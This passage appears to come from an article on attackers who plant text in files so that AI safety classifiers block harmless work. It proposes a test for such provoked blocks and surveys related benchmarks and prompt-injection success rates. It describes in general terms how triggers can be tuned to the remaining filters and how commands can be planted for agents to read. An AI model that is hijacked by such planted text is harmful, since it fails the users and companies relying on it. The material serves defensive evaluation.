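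The blog post on the Hades packages objects to both companies' programmes because a trustworthy analyst may still have to examine a file that an attacker wrote. Exempting that analyst from one filter stops the file from triggering it, but the file could still trigger others. The text in the Hades packages was about biological and nuclear weapons, so an analyst exempt from the cybersecurity filter could still run into the biology filter. An attacker can also choose text to suit whichever filters remain.

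Knowing who a user is may not be enough to judge a request. In its guidance on Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic lists reverse engineering malware as a benign use that the classifiers aren't intended to block, but it prohibits developing or debugging malware. The same malicious file could accompany either request, so the system has to work out what the user wants done with the file.

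Trusted accounts also attract attackers. Someone who steals one, or plants commands in a file that its owner's agent reads, can use a model that refuses fewer requests. Goller argues that the most important limits belong in the customer's own systems, where they restrict what an agent can reach regardless of what the model does. Illumio sells such controls, but Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about its own agents after finding that model safeguards sometimes fail.

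### A test for provoked false positives

Because ordinary refusal rates don't measure provoked blocks, developers need a separate test. A useful one would specify four things:

- **Attacker access.** The testers should state whether the attacker can only plant text, can also send requests and see the results, or has the filter's parameters. They should also state how many attempts the attacker gets.
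- **Harmless test set.** It should contain work that the system's users really do, including legitimate requests on sensitive subjects. The attacker develops triggers on one part of the set, and the testers measure the results on another.
- **Worst-case blocking rate.** This is the share of harmless items that the system accepts normally but blocks when they carry the attacker's most effective trigger.
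- **Detection retained.** Testers should measure how many harmful items the complete system still catches, with and without the trigger. A filter that never blocks anything would otherwise get a perfect score.

Attacks can succeed much more often when the attacker gets many attempts. Anthropic reports that, on a test of prompt injection, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt and 5% to 6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses. That test measured hijacked agents rather than provoked refusals, but if provoked refusals show a similar gap, reporting only the single-attempt rate would hide it.

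The size of the test set also limits how small an effect testers can rule out. If a trigger blocks none of 300 harmless items, its true blocking rate is probably below about 3 / 300, or 1%. Ruling out smaller effects takes more items.

Switching to a weaker model can hide a provoked block, because the user still gets an answer. Inspect, a testing tool from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), records Claude's classifier refusals separately and notes which model produced each answer, according to AISI's *Fallbacks*. Testers should count switches to a weaker model as well as outright blocks. They should also count null results, since a system that blocks nothing may have skipped the check.

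Existing benchmarks cover parts of this test. According to Campbell and colleagues, OR-Bench measures only over-refusal, FORTRESS measures both over-refusal and successful jailbreaks, and CyberSecEval 2 measures false refusals on artificial security challenges. Li and colleagues note that research on over-refusal has mostly used fixed sets of prompts rather than attackers who write their own. SafeRAG and BackdoorLLM come closer because they include attackers who provoke refusals, SafeRAG with planted documents and BackdoorLLM with poisoned training data. Testers could also try flooding a system with false detections, an attack described in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue.

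Companies also need a way to decide which provoked blocks to fix first. The first criterion in Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks is how much hacking ability a technique gives an attacker, and a technique that gives none gets the lowest rating. Text that only makes a filter block harmless work gives no such ability, so it would start at the bottom of the scale no matter how many people it stopped from working.
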